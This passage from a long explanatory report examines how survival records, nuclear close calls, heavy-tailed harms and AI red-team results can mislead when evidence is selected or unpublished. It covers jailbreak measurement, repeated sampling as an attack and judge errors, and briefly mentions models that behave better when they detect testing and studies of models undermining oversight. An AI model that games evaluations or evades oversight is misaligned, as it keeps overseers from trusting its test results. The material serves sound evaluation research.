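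They then tested whether selection could have misled them. Humans may have needed a long time to develop language, writing and science before anyone could study the species' past. If that took a fixed time τ, every scientist would find at least τ years of survival, however dangerous the world was. They therefore calculated the chance of lasting until now given that humanity had lasted until τ:

e^(−μ(t − τ))

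If τ is 190,000 years, a rate of one in 14,000 is no longer almost impossible, because the chance of surviving the last 10,000 years at that rate is about 50%. If τ were the full 200,000 years, the species' survival would provide no evidence about μ.

Thomas objects that lasting until τ is also evidence. Its probability is e^(−μτ), which is about two in a million at the same rate. Multiplying the two parts restores the original likelihood:

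e^(−μτ) × e^(−μ(t − τ)) = e^(−μt)

The same result holds when the time needed to become observers is random, provided it is independent of the extinction risk. The chance that humans have become observers by now, given that they have survived, is then the same for every value of μ, so it multiplies every likelihood by the same factor and doesn't affect how the rates compare. Thomas uses the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang in the same way for Tegmark and Bostrom's problem, and finds that the average time between vacuum decays is at least 4.5 billion years. This is a tighter limit than the 2.5 billion years Tegmark and Bostrom found without using survival as evidence.

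In practice, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues and Thomas disagree less than their formulas suggest. If becoming observers depends on a single chance event, the adjustment moves the limit from one in 14,000 to one in 12,000 at most. In a very dangerous world, the few species that produced scientists would have done so unusually fast, so those scientists would find that their species had a short history. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider a fixed waiting time implausible. Some people in Africa made art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

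They also checked their result against evidence that does not depend on human survival. The highest typical extinction rate they cite for mammals is 1.8 per million species per year, or about one in 560,000. That is well below both limits based on 200,000 years of survival, though somewhat above the one based on the whole genus. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. The Toba supervolcano erupted 74,000 years ago and, according to a disputed theory, nearly wiped out humanity. If humans survived only by great luck, other species should show signs of the disaster too, but most great ape populations did not collapse at that time. Such checks are useful whichever side is right about the anthropic shadow, because chimpanzees' genes could carry traces of the disaster whether or not humans survived it.

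### What would bring the shadow back

The two effects cancel unless survivors have a reason to ignore their own survival, which is the evidence in the first row of the table. One possible reason is that nobody can observe their own non-existence, so people should treat their existence as certain and reason from there.

A game of Russian roulette shows why it is a mistake to treat survival as certain. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and another fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. If survival is treated as certain, the player has learned nothing about which gun it is and, by that reasoning, has no reason to keep it rather than switch for the next round.

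If 2,000 people play, about 1,000 survive the first round, and 999 of them hold the safer gun. About 998 survive the second round if they all keep their guns, but only about two do if they all switch. A survivor who wants to stay alive should therefore treat survival as evidence of holding the safer gun, even though no dead player can report the opposite result.

In an online debate about this game, one commenter argued that survivors should use a likelihood conditioned on their survival, which leaves out this evidence. The commenter later withdrew the argument, after conceding that it was incoherent to treat survival as certain when estimating the risk but not when deciding whether to pull the trigger again.

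However, survival is evidence about a risk only when the risk was uncertain to begin with. *Datasets that change the odds you exist* contrasts two revolver games. In one, a player who survives can infer that the revolver is empty, so another round is safe. In the other, everyone knows that half the chambers of every revolver hold bullets, so a survivor faces the same risk as before.

The other argument for the anthropic shadow assumes that there are many inhabited planets. Whatever the eruption rate, observers on at least one of them will probably reach the present stage of history. If people should compare themselves only with observers at that stage, having reached it is no evidence about the rate.

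Whether this works depends on how people should reason about their own place in the world. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, they should reason as if they were picked at random from a group of observers, the reference class. Under the *self-indication assumption*, they should also treat their existence as evidence for worlds with more observers, in proportion to the number. In the online discussion of Thomas's paper, a commenter named Trammell tested both rules on a small example. A planet lasts at most two periods, and the chance of extinction between them is either 1/2 or 1/10, with each equally likely beforehand. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, added a second planet with the same risk. The table extends their example to a very large number of planets.

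| Rule for observers in the second period | Probability that the risk is 1/2 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary updating on survival | 36% |
| Either assumption, one planet | 36% |
| Self-sampling among all observers, two planets | 39% |
| Self-sampling among all observers, many planets | 41% |
| Self-indication, any number of planets | 36% |
| Self-sampling among second-period observers only, many planets | 50% |

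The self-indication assumption leaves no shadow. The number of people who reach the second period is proportional to the chance of surviving until then, so the assumption restores exactly the evidence that the shadow argument omits. Self-sampling among all observers gives slightly higher figures when there are several planets. Trammell attributes the difference to the *doomsday argument*, which holds that people should expect to live in a world with relatively few observers. With many planets, this form of self-sampling would already have led people in the first period to put the probability of the higher risk at 56%, and survival still lowers it to 41%.

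Only the last rule in the table keeps the probability at 50%, as the shadow requires. Trammell doubted that anyone endorses that rule, and Finnveden noted that Ćirković and colleagues had not argued for such a reference class. The class is also hard to define outside a toy example. "The same point in history" could mean the same time since a planet formed, since life began or since its inhabitants learned to speak, and each definition would select different observers.

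Scott Alexander raised a related puzzle in the same discussion. Most planets are probably hostile to life, yet people find themselves on a hospitable one, and selection seems to explain why. Trammell answered that the Earth's long history is good evidence about the Earth, though poor evidence about other planets. Forecasting the next eruption here requires only the Earth's eruption rate.

As of December 2026, no journal appears to have published a reply to Thomas, but the broader disagreement continues. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) presents a method for finding the correct likelihood when observers' existence affects what they can see. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) describes a dispute over whether to count the existence of life as evidence or assume it from the start, and its own argument depends on counting it. Thomas has the better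 case for estimating the risks to one's own world, because the anthropic shadow returns only under rules that few people would accept in a game of roulette.

### Nuclear close calls

Several crises and false alarms have brought the nuclear powers close to war. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues quote President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis leading to nuclear war was "somewhere between one out of three and even." Such estimates may look reasonable individually but can together imply that the world has been very lucky. If ten close calls each had an independent 25% chance of causing a war, the chance of avoiding war every time was 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%.

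One explanation, an anthropic one, is that even if humanity had destroyed itself in 99% of possible worlds, people would still find themselves in one where it had not. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* describes this argument in order to reject it. *Nuclear fine tuning how many worlds have been destroyed* defends a version of it by analogy with a debate about God. Some philosophers argue that the physical constants are so well suited to life that somebody must have chosen them. Others reply that if many universes exist, some will suit life by chance. The paper argues that if this reply succeeds, the existence of many worlds also undermines the inference from a peaceful history to a low risk of nuclear catastrophe.

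A simpler explanation is that the estimates are too high. If each of the ten close calls had a 25% chance of causing war, the chance of ten peaceful outcomes was 5.6%, compared with 78% if each had a 2.5% chance. The likelihood ratio favours the lower figure by about 14 to 1, so someone who began with even odds should now give the higher figure a probability of 7%. *Anthropics made easy?* likewise treats survival of the Cold War as evidence that it was less dangerous.

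*Anthropic Arguments and MAD*, a post about mutually assured destruction (MAD), argues that even someone who accepts the anthropic shadow can't apply it in full here, because a nuclear war would probably have left many survivors. On its account, a peaceful history is over-represented among observers only by the ratio of today's population to the population there would have been after a war. The closer that ratio is to one, the stronger the evidence a peaceful history provides. The table applies this rule to the two hypotheses above.

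| Population after a war, relative to today's | Evidence for the lower figure | Probability left for the higher figure |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 14 to 1 | 7% |
| Half | 8 to 1 | 11% |
| A tenth | 2.6 to 1 | 28% |
| Nobody | 1 to 1 | 50% |

Even if a war would have left half as many people to look back on it, peace is still fairly strong evidence that the estimates of the risk of war are too high. The anthropic reading makes a large difference only if the war would have killed nearly everyone or prevented most later generations from being born.

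The estimates may also be high for ordinary reasons. Historians remember the most frightening episodes as close calls, and later accounts may dwell on the one decision that seemed to prevent war while neglecting other safeguards that would have worked. Like nuclear precursor scores, the estimates depend heavily on which facts the analyst treats as fixed. If all ten come from someone who underestimates how reluctant leaders are to launch, they may all be too high for the same reason.

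Lowering every estimate by the same factor would be a mistake. If three of the ten episodes had a 25% chance of causing war and the other seven had almost none, the chance of peace through all ten was about 42%, so the peace needs no further explanation. Kennedy's estimate for 1962 implies a chance of peace between a half and two thirds. The peaceful record is evidence against a long series of very dangerous episodes, but it can't show that any particular episode was safe.

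### Short histories and changing risks

A clean history can be poor evidence of safety even without an anthropic shadow. The simplest reason is that many histories are short. The United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) have both had nuclear weapons since 1949, so by 2026 they had avoided nuclear war for 77 years. By the rule of three, we can say with 95% confidence that the yearly risk was below about 3.9%. At a constant 3.9%, the chance of a war in the next 25 years would be 63%. The true risk may be much lower, but the peaceful record alone can't rule out one that high.

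A long history helps only if the danger has stayed the same or declined. Humanity's 200,000 years cover asteroids and volcanoes, but nearly all of that time passed before anyone had built a nuclear weapon. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues stress that their limits don't apply to such new dangers. They name biotechnology and artificial general intelligence among the possible sources of future risk, and warn against dismissing dangers because they now seem implausible. Tegmark and Bostrom likewise exclude most man-made disasters from their own limits. If one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause extinction, Kennedy's odds imply that the risk in 1962 alone was more than four times the highest yearly rate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues allow for all natural causes.

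Rising risk can make even a well-measured history misleading. Suppose a technology has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in each year of its first decade, and this yearly chance doubles every decade, reaching 1.6% in the fifth. The chance of no catastrophe in the first 50 years is 73%, so a clean record would be unsurprising. In the sixth decade, the yearly risk is 3.2% and the chance of at least one catastrophe is 28%, slightly more than in the previous 50 years. An analyst who knew the exact average risk for those 50 years, 0.62% a year, and assumed it would continue would predict a chance of only 6% for the sixth decade.

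### Heavy tails

History can also mislead when the distribution of harm is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few enormous events cause most of the harm. A common example is the Pareto distribution, in which the probability that an event is at least x times the minimum size is x^(−a). A smaller exponent a means a heavier tail.

With an exponent of 1.1, the mean size is 11 times the minimum, but about 93% of events are smaller than the mean. The remaining 7% account for 79% of the expected harm. In a record of ten events, there is a 48% chance that all ten are smaller than the true mean. In that case the record's average must be too low, even if it includes every event and none of them threatened the people keeping the record.

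Events at least 1,000 times the minimum size cause half of the expected harm, but only one event in 2,000 is that large, so even a record of 100 events has a 95% chance of including none of them. They would be missing simply because they are rare, so Jill on Mars would have the same difficulty as Jack.

Fitting a curve to the smaller events can give some idea of the larger ones, but the estimate depends heavily on the exponent. With 50 events and a true exponent of 1.1, the standard error is about 0.16, so a typical 95% interval would run from 0.8 to 1.4. An event 1,000 times the minimum size occurs about once in 16,000 events if the exponent is 1.4, but about once in 250 if it is 0.8. If the exponent is 1 or below, the mean is infinite, so in practice the average harm depends on the largest event physically possible. The history of smaller events provides no information about that limit,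 so analysts have to estimate it from what they know about the hazard itself, such as the number of weapons that exist or the size of the asteroids that cross the Earth's orbit.

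## Reading red-team results when some go unpublished

A record of past harm shows little about dangers that are new or very rare, so developers and researchers also use *red-teaming*, which means deliberately trying to make an AI system behave harmfully in order to find its weaknesses. If the testers observe no harmful behaviour, they have a *clean result*. Otherwise they usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that they scored as producing harmful behaviour. Testers often choose which of these results to publish, and that choice can change how much readers can infer from a published result.

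### What a fully reported test shows

To see how far a clean result on n independent prompts favours a lower failure rate p₀ over a higher one p₁, divide its chance under p₁ by its chance under p₀:

likelihood ratio of a clean result = ((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀))ⁿ

For the 520 prompts of AdvBench, this formula gave the earlier ratios of 0.77 for rare failures and 0.07 for more common ones. Kaur also uses it to calculate how many prompts a developer needs for a clean result to shift the odds tenfold towards the lower of two failure rates, when the lower rate is half the higher one. The developer needs 458 prompts if the higher rate is 1%, 4,602 if it is 0.1% and 46,049 if it is 0.01%. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, so these suites can provide good evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones.

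A single failure can be evidence that the failure rate is low. One failure in 520 prompts favours a rate of 0.5% over a rate of 1% by about 7 to 1, because both rates predict more than one failure. A clean result would favour the lower rate by about 14 to 1. Between rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure favours the higher rate, but only by 1.5 to 1. Whatever the rate, a failure that other people can reproduce proves that the model is capable of the behaviour, which clean results can never rule out.

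Comparing two models takes more data than judging one. If an old model fails 1% of the time and a new one fails 0.5% of the time, a test with AdvBench has only a 23% chance of detecting the improvement. An 80% chance would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

Skilled red-teamers run a campaign in which each attempt builds on the last, rather than working through a fixed list of prompts. The evidence from a campaign depends on how often it would succeed against both kinds of model. The rates below are illustrative.

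| Chance of success against an unsafe model | Chance of success against a safe model | Likelihood ratio if the campaign succeeds | Likelihood ratio if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 0.11 |
| 90% | 85% | 1.06 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 1 |

All three campaigns succeed against 90% of unsafe models. In the first row, a single campaign changes the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of nine, whether it succeeds or fails. In the last row, neither result is evidence, because the campaign succeeds just as often against safe models. This could happen if the testers count harmless answers as harmful, or if they ask for things that a safe model should provide. Readers therefore learn little from a report that a campaign "succeeded 90% of the time" until they know how often it would succeed against an acceptably safe model.

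Kaur recommends measuring the first column on a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Laboratories often build such models but almost never report how many of their own attacks work on them. The second column is harder to measure because it requires a model that everyone agrees is safe. Even measurements from a good reference model can be misleading if the model under test detects that it is being tested and behaves better than usual.

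A campaign also counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains. When an expert sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last response, the prompts are not independent tests, and counting them as if they were would greatly exaggerate the evidence from a clean result.

### When attack success rates are comparable

People use attack success rates to rank models and attack methods. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is valid only if the rates estimate quantities that make sense to compare and the tests measure those quantities accurately.

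One well-known comparison of two *jailbreaks* (ways of getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse) failed the first condition. It reported that one method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and the other on 31%. But the first method's score was based on the most promising of 392 responses to each request, while the second's was based on a single response. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one in 392 is harmful is 98%.

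Repeating a request many times can be an effective attack on its own. Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 requests to a version of Meta's Llama 2 without any jailbreak, sampling 50 responses to each at a setting that makes responses very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response was judged a successful attack. An earlier study reported 31% for single responses to the same requests, and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks with about 50 tries each. The two studies used different judges, so 83% and 88% are not exactly comparable, but much of the best jailbreak's apparent advantage may have come from having more tries.

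How many times a red team should try each prompt depends on the danger being tested. One try is a fair test of what an ordinary user will see, but someone who wants instructions for a weapon can ask hundreds of times. The success rates for one try and for hundreds can both be correct for the same model, and a comparison between models is misleading if it mixes the two.

Many attacks also have adjustable settings, and researchers may report only the most successful one. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found that, across two families of attack and three models, the share of requests for which at least one setting worked was 18 to 33 percentage points higher than the success rate of the best single setting. A developer who prepared only for the best setting would have missed those extra requests.

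Scoring errors can break the second condition. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each produce harmful responses half the time, and a software judge scores 80% of each model's responses correctly. The observed rates still differ, at 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different mistakes on each model.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True attack success rate | 50% | 50% |
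| Harmful responses the judge catches | 76% | 90% |
| Harmless responses the judge wrongly flags | 16% | 30% |
| Observed attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

Testers who know both error rates can recover the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

For model A this is (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16), or 0.5. The correction requires people to check a sample of responses from each model, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies rarely report a judge's accuracy for each model separately. One research team noted that the judges used to test its attack often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but seldom made this mistake with other models.

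Sometimes the same software, called the judge, guides an attack and then scores it. An attack that searches for outputs the judge rates as harmful will also find outputs it rates as harmful by mistake. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends using separate software for the two jobs where possible, and warns that evidence of a judge's accuracy may no longer apply once someone replaces the model it runs on.

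A jailbreak's success rate can be a poor measure of danger when answering the test requests wouldn't clearly break the rules. The study with 17 jailbreaks reported success rates above 80% on two OpenAI models for requests about political activities, and presented this as a failure to enforce OpenAI's rules. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and judged that answering only one would clearly break the rules, while seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed.

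### Selection by attackers and by developers

Selective publication can distort the published record even when every team measures accurately and reports honestly. Suppose many research teams try a jailbreak that works 5% of the time. Each team makes 100 attempts and publishes only if at least ten succeed. About one team in 35 will publish, and those teams will report success rates at least double the true rate, averaging 10.6%. Larger tests almost remove this problem. If each team made 1,000 attempts and kept the 10% threshold, practically none would publish by luck.

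Developers have an incentive to publish their cleanest red-team results. Suppose a model fails on 1% of prompts, and its developer runs ten suites of 100 prompts each. Each suite has a 37% chance of finding no failures, and the chance that at least one of the ten finds none is about 99%. If the developer publishes only its cleanest suite, readers will almost certainly see no failures, although the ten suites together probably found about ten.

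If a developer chooses a suite of 100 prompts in advance, a result with no failures is 0.40 times as likely if the failure rate is 1% as if it is 0.1%, which is some evidence for the lower rate. If the developer instead runs ten such suites and reports only the one with the fewest failures, the ratio for a report of no failures is 0.99. Selection has removed nearly all the evidence, even though readers see the same result in both cases.

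When a company publishes only its cleanest red-team suite, readers can partly correct for the selection if they know how many suites it ran. If a single suite of 100 prompts produces no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate. The bound rises to about 5% if that suite was the cleanest of ten, and to about 7% if it was the cleanest of 100. Readers who don't know how many suites the company ran can't calculate a reliable bound.

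Someone who reads mostly academic papers on jailbreaks will tend to think models are easier to attack than they are, while someone who reads mostly developers' reports will tend to think models are safer than they are. Averaging the two sets of results won't cancel out these biases, because the papers and reports usually measure different things. For example, a paper might measure how often a new attack succeeds, while a developer's report measures how a model responds to a standard list of requests.

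### Evidence of selective disclosure in AI

The best-documented case concerns Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by popularity. Users vote for the better of two anonymous responses, and the votes determine each model's score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the site let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. The researchers identified 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and ten that Google tested in the same period.

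They also tested how much a developer can gain this way by submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Each identical copy's score had a 95% interval of about 20 points either way. With that much uncertainty, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would, on average, score about 20 points above its true score.

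Choosing among versions that really differ can produce a larger gain, but Singh and colleagues' estimates conflict. Their summary of a simulation gives about 100 points from ten versions, while their fuller description gives about 50 points from 20. Several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the same ranking, and they disclose this. Their study is strong evidence that developers will publish selectively when they can. It doesn't show that developers do the same with safety tests, where a company that hides a failure may face legal or commercial consequences when users discover it.

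The evidence from safety reports is mostly about missing detail. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures by leading developers and found only one result that included exact numbers of failures and trials. None of the disclosures gave the information needed to tell how far the trials depended on each other. Kaur calls this review preliminary. The missing numbers don't prove that anybody hid a bad result, but they prevent readers from checking.

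Anthropic's 2023 report on its Claude 2 model shows how much such details matter. Four of the 328 test prompts led to a response scored as more harmful than a standard refusal, a rate of 1.2% (95% interval 0.3% to 3.1%). However, the company sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. If all the harmful ones came from those four prompts, there were between four and 20, so the rate per response was between 0.24% and 1.2%. The rate per response matters more to users, who usually see one response to each prompt.

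Selection can also happen between collecting a result and reporting it. For a risk report in February 2026, Anthropic asked 16 of its staff whether Claude Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Five gave answers that implied a higher risk than the others' answers, and the company contacted those five to clarify. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* objected that one of the five had never directly said so, and that following up only with people who gave worrying answers could bias the result. If any of the other 11 had understated the risk because they misunderstood the question, the follow-up would have missed it.

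METR saw only summaries of these conversations and found no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. It also agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence. This included its own tests and months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a field of research. Such a clean record can be informative, since many people would have noticed that change and had reasons to announce it.

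In a later case, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two, although the company thought its estimate more likely too high than too low. The public statement matched the central estimate but left out how close it was to the threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), evaluators who had seen the private version agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

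The size of publication bias in red-teaming is unknown because, as of December 2026, nobody appears to have followed a complete set of red-team tests to see which ones became public. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that a surprising attack is easier to turn into a paper than a defence that has survived every attack so far, since a later attack may still break the defence. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, write that AI researchers seldom publish negative results. Both claims are plausible, but neither paper includes a count of unpublished tests.

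### What outside evaluators may publish

Independent evaluators have less reason than developers to prefer clean results, but they usually depend on developers for access and accept limits on what they publish. The most serious limit is a company's power to block a whole report, because readers may never learn that the report existed. Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of METR's review of its February report, but it neither used this right nor redacted anything. METR was free to say throughout that it was working on the review, so readers could have noticed if the review never appeared.

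Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's risk assessments in October, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, describes the terms for the team's six members. Anthropic can require them to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may describe these redactions publicly and say whether it considers them justified, without revealing what they cover.

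Redactions can still be extensive. METR reported in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that assessment, a broader right than the one announced in October. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely share its main conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

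Readers of such a report get an informed verdict but can't check most of the reasoning behind it. Such redactions don't necessarily favour the company. If it removes everything about training methods, whether reassuring or alarming, the remaining evidence may still be balanced. But readers can't confirm this, so it helps if the evaluator has the right to say whether the missing evidence mattered. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, apart from the cases it points out, METR left out no redacted information that was important to its conclusions.

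OpenAI announced its own arrangements on November 16. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how staff from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire work inside the company, each group within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own training or oversight. Apollo secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception.

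OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would give outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. The scope of access matters as much as the right to publish, because evaluators can't report on tests they haven't seen.

Delays can also mislead readers, even if every report eventually appears. Suppose evaluators finish 20 reports at a steady pace over a year, ten of them clean and ten describing serious problems. If the clean reports are published immediately and the others six months later, readers at the end of the year will have seen ten clean reports and five that describe problems, so the share with problems will look like a third when it is half. Delaying every report by the same amount would avoid this bias.

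Some secrecy is reasonable, because delaying publication can give a company time to fix a weakness before criminals learn of it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) recommends against publishing exact attack prompts and code, partly because developers could otherwise train their models to pass those particular tests. It proposes keeping the full evidence in secure storage and letting authorised auditors examine it, which protects dangerous details without hiding the results or relying on developers' own assurances.

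Outside evaluators also rely on what employees are willing to tell them. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. The three researchers also fear that the way OpenAI communicated the dismissals has discouraged open disagreement. If it has, evaluators may hear less about problems, even when their contracts let them publish everything they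 learn.

### What a register revealed in medicine

Medical researchers can sometimes measure selective publication directly. Drug companies must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) which trials they intend to use in support of a new drug, and how they plan to measure success, before they know the results. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) used FDA records to compare the agency's own judgement of 74 antidepressant trials with what appeared in journals.

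| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive despite the FDA's judgement | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Someone who read only the journals would have found 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) appeared positive. In the FDA's records, only 51% of trials were positive. The drugs' average effect was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the full data, so selective publication and reporting had inflated it by about a third. The drugs still worked better than a placebo on average, but less well than the journals had led doctors to believe.

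Anyone who looked only for missing papers would have overlooked the 11 trials whose results became positive when they were published. In many of them, the article emphasised a different result from the one the researchers had planned to use. An AI developer could similarly test a model for several kinds of harm and report the kind on which it did best. Readers could detect the change only by comparing the report with a plan recorded before the test.

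### Correcting the published results without a register

Where no register exists, analysts look for signs of missing studies in the published ones. A *funnel plot* shows each study's result against its precision. Small studies should scatter widely on both sides of the true effect, and large studies should lie close to it, so the points form a funnel. If researchers leave small, disappointing studies unpublished, the wide end of the funnel will be sparse on one side.

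*Trim-and-fill* turns this idea into a correction. It removes the small studies that make the funnel lopsided and estimates the centre from the rest. It then puts the removed studies back and adds an imaginary mirror image of each one to represent the studies assumed to be missing.

*Selection models* estimate how a study's result affects its chance of publication. If studies with disappointing results are a third as likely to be published as others, each published one should count three times as much. The same reasoning applies when estimating total harms by dividing the number recorded by the probability that a harm is recorded.

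Such methods can work well in the right conditions. In *Novel methods to deal with publication biases*, Moreno, Sutton and colleagues (2009) applied a method based on the funnel plot to the journal versions of the antidepressant trials. The method extends the trend from small studies to large ones to estimate what an extremely large study would have found. The corrected average was close to the average from the FDA's full data. But these trials were alike in important ways, since they all compared similar drugs with a placebo in patients with depression and measured the effect on comparable scales.

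Red-team tests are much less alike. Suppose some researchers develop elaborate attacks by hand, test them on 50 requests and succeed 60% of the time. Others run a simple automated attack on 2,000 requests and succeed 10% of the time. Both groups publish all their results. The small studies all have high success rates, so the funnel plot looks lopsided and an analyst may conclude that small studies with low rates are missing. If trim-and-fill took 10% as the centre, it would add imaginary studies with a success rate of −40%, or about 0.8% on the log-odds scale, which analysts often use to avoid impossible values. No such studies were missing, and the "corrected" average would not describe either attack.

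A funnel plot also can't distinguish selective publication from differences in judges and models. Some small studies may use a stricter judge, and a developer may update a model between two tests without changing its name.

A funnel plot can also miss a bias that is present. If every team uses the same 520 prompts, the studies are all about the same size, so the plot can't compare small studies with large ones. The failure rate also affects how precise a study appears. In tests of 500 prompts, an observed failure rate of 1% has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, while a rate of 20% has one of about 1.8 points. Tests with lower rates therefore look more precise even though they are no larger, which makes the funnel lopsided even if every result is published.

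Selection models have a different weakness, which remains even if the analyst knows the exact publication rule. The table uses the earlier example of teams that make 100 attempts each and publish only if at least ten succeed.

| True success rate | Share of teams that publish | Average rate in published papers |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.09% | 10.3% |
| 5% | 2.8% | 10.6% |
| 8% | 28% | 11.4% |
| 20% | 99.8% | 20.0% |

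The published average is almost the same whether the true rate is 3% or 5%. With ten papers, chance alone typically moves the average by about 0.3 percentage points, as much as the difference between those two rows. The analyst would also have to guess the publication rule, which probably varies between teams. A published average near 20% would be fairly trustworthy, because hardly any teams would have left their results unpublished.

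The middle column differs far more between rows than the last one does. Suppose ten teams have published. If about 350 teams tried the attack, the true rate must be close to 5%, and if only about 36 did, it must be close to 8%. An analyst could tell these cases apart by counting the teams that tried, but not by reading the ten papers more closely. A single company has some of the same information, because it knows how many suites it ran before choosing one to publish.

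Funnel methods and selection models might be useful for AI if many teams tried the same attack on the same version of a model, with the same judge and different numbers of prompts. For most published red-team results, it is safer to calculate how many unpublished tests it would take to overturn the conclusion. Suppose a developer publishes one clean suite of 100 prompts and a critic suspects a failure rate of 3%. At that rate, a suite chosen in advance would be clean only about 5% of the time, so the result is fairly strong evidence against the critic's estimate. If the developer ran 15 suites and published the cleanest, the chance that the published suite is clean rises to about 52%, and the result is only weak evidence. The reader then has to judge whether the developer is likely to have run that many.

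## Collecting records that are less selective

Corrections for missing incidents depend on assumptions about what is missing, and better data make those assumptions less important. Governments and companies can collect records in ways that let fewer failures get filtered out before they reach the analyst, but every method has drawbacks and adds its own bias.

| Method | Filter it mainly removes | Main cost | New bias |
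|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting | Unwillingness to disclose | Paperwork and legal risk | Favours harms above the legal threshold, at companies that look for them |
| Confidential near-miss reporting | Fear of punishment | An independent body to run it | Favours people who gain from immunity |
| Active surveillance | The need for somebody to report | Shared definitions and data formats | Covers only harms that somebody thought to define |
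| Random audits of logs | Failure to notice | Review time and loss of privacy | Leaves out use without logs |
| Advance registration of tests | Selective publication | Planning and disclosure | Favours tests that are easy to plan |

### Mandatory reporting

A legal duty to report can reveal failures that a company would rather keep private. These are the main duties in the European Union, California and New York as of December 2026.

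| | EU, high-risk systems | EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches under the code of practice | "Critical safety incident" | Same as California |
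| Who reports | Provider | Provider | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |
| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger |
| Public data | None required | None required | Anonymised yearly totals from January 2027 | Anonymised totals from January 2028 |
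| Status | Little practical effect before December 2027 | In force | In force | Starts January 1, 2027 |

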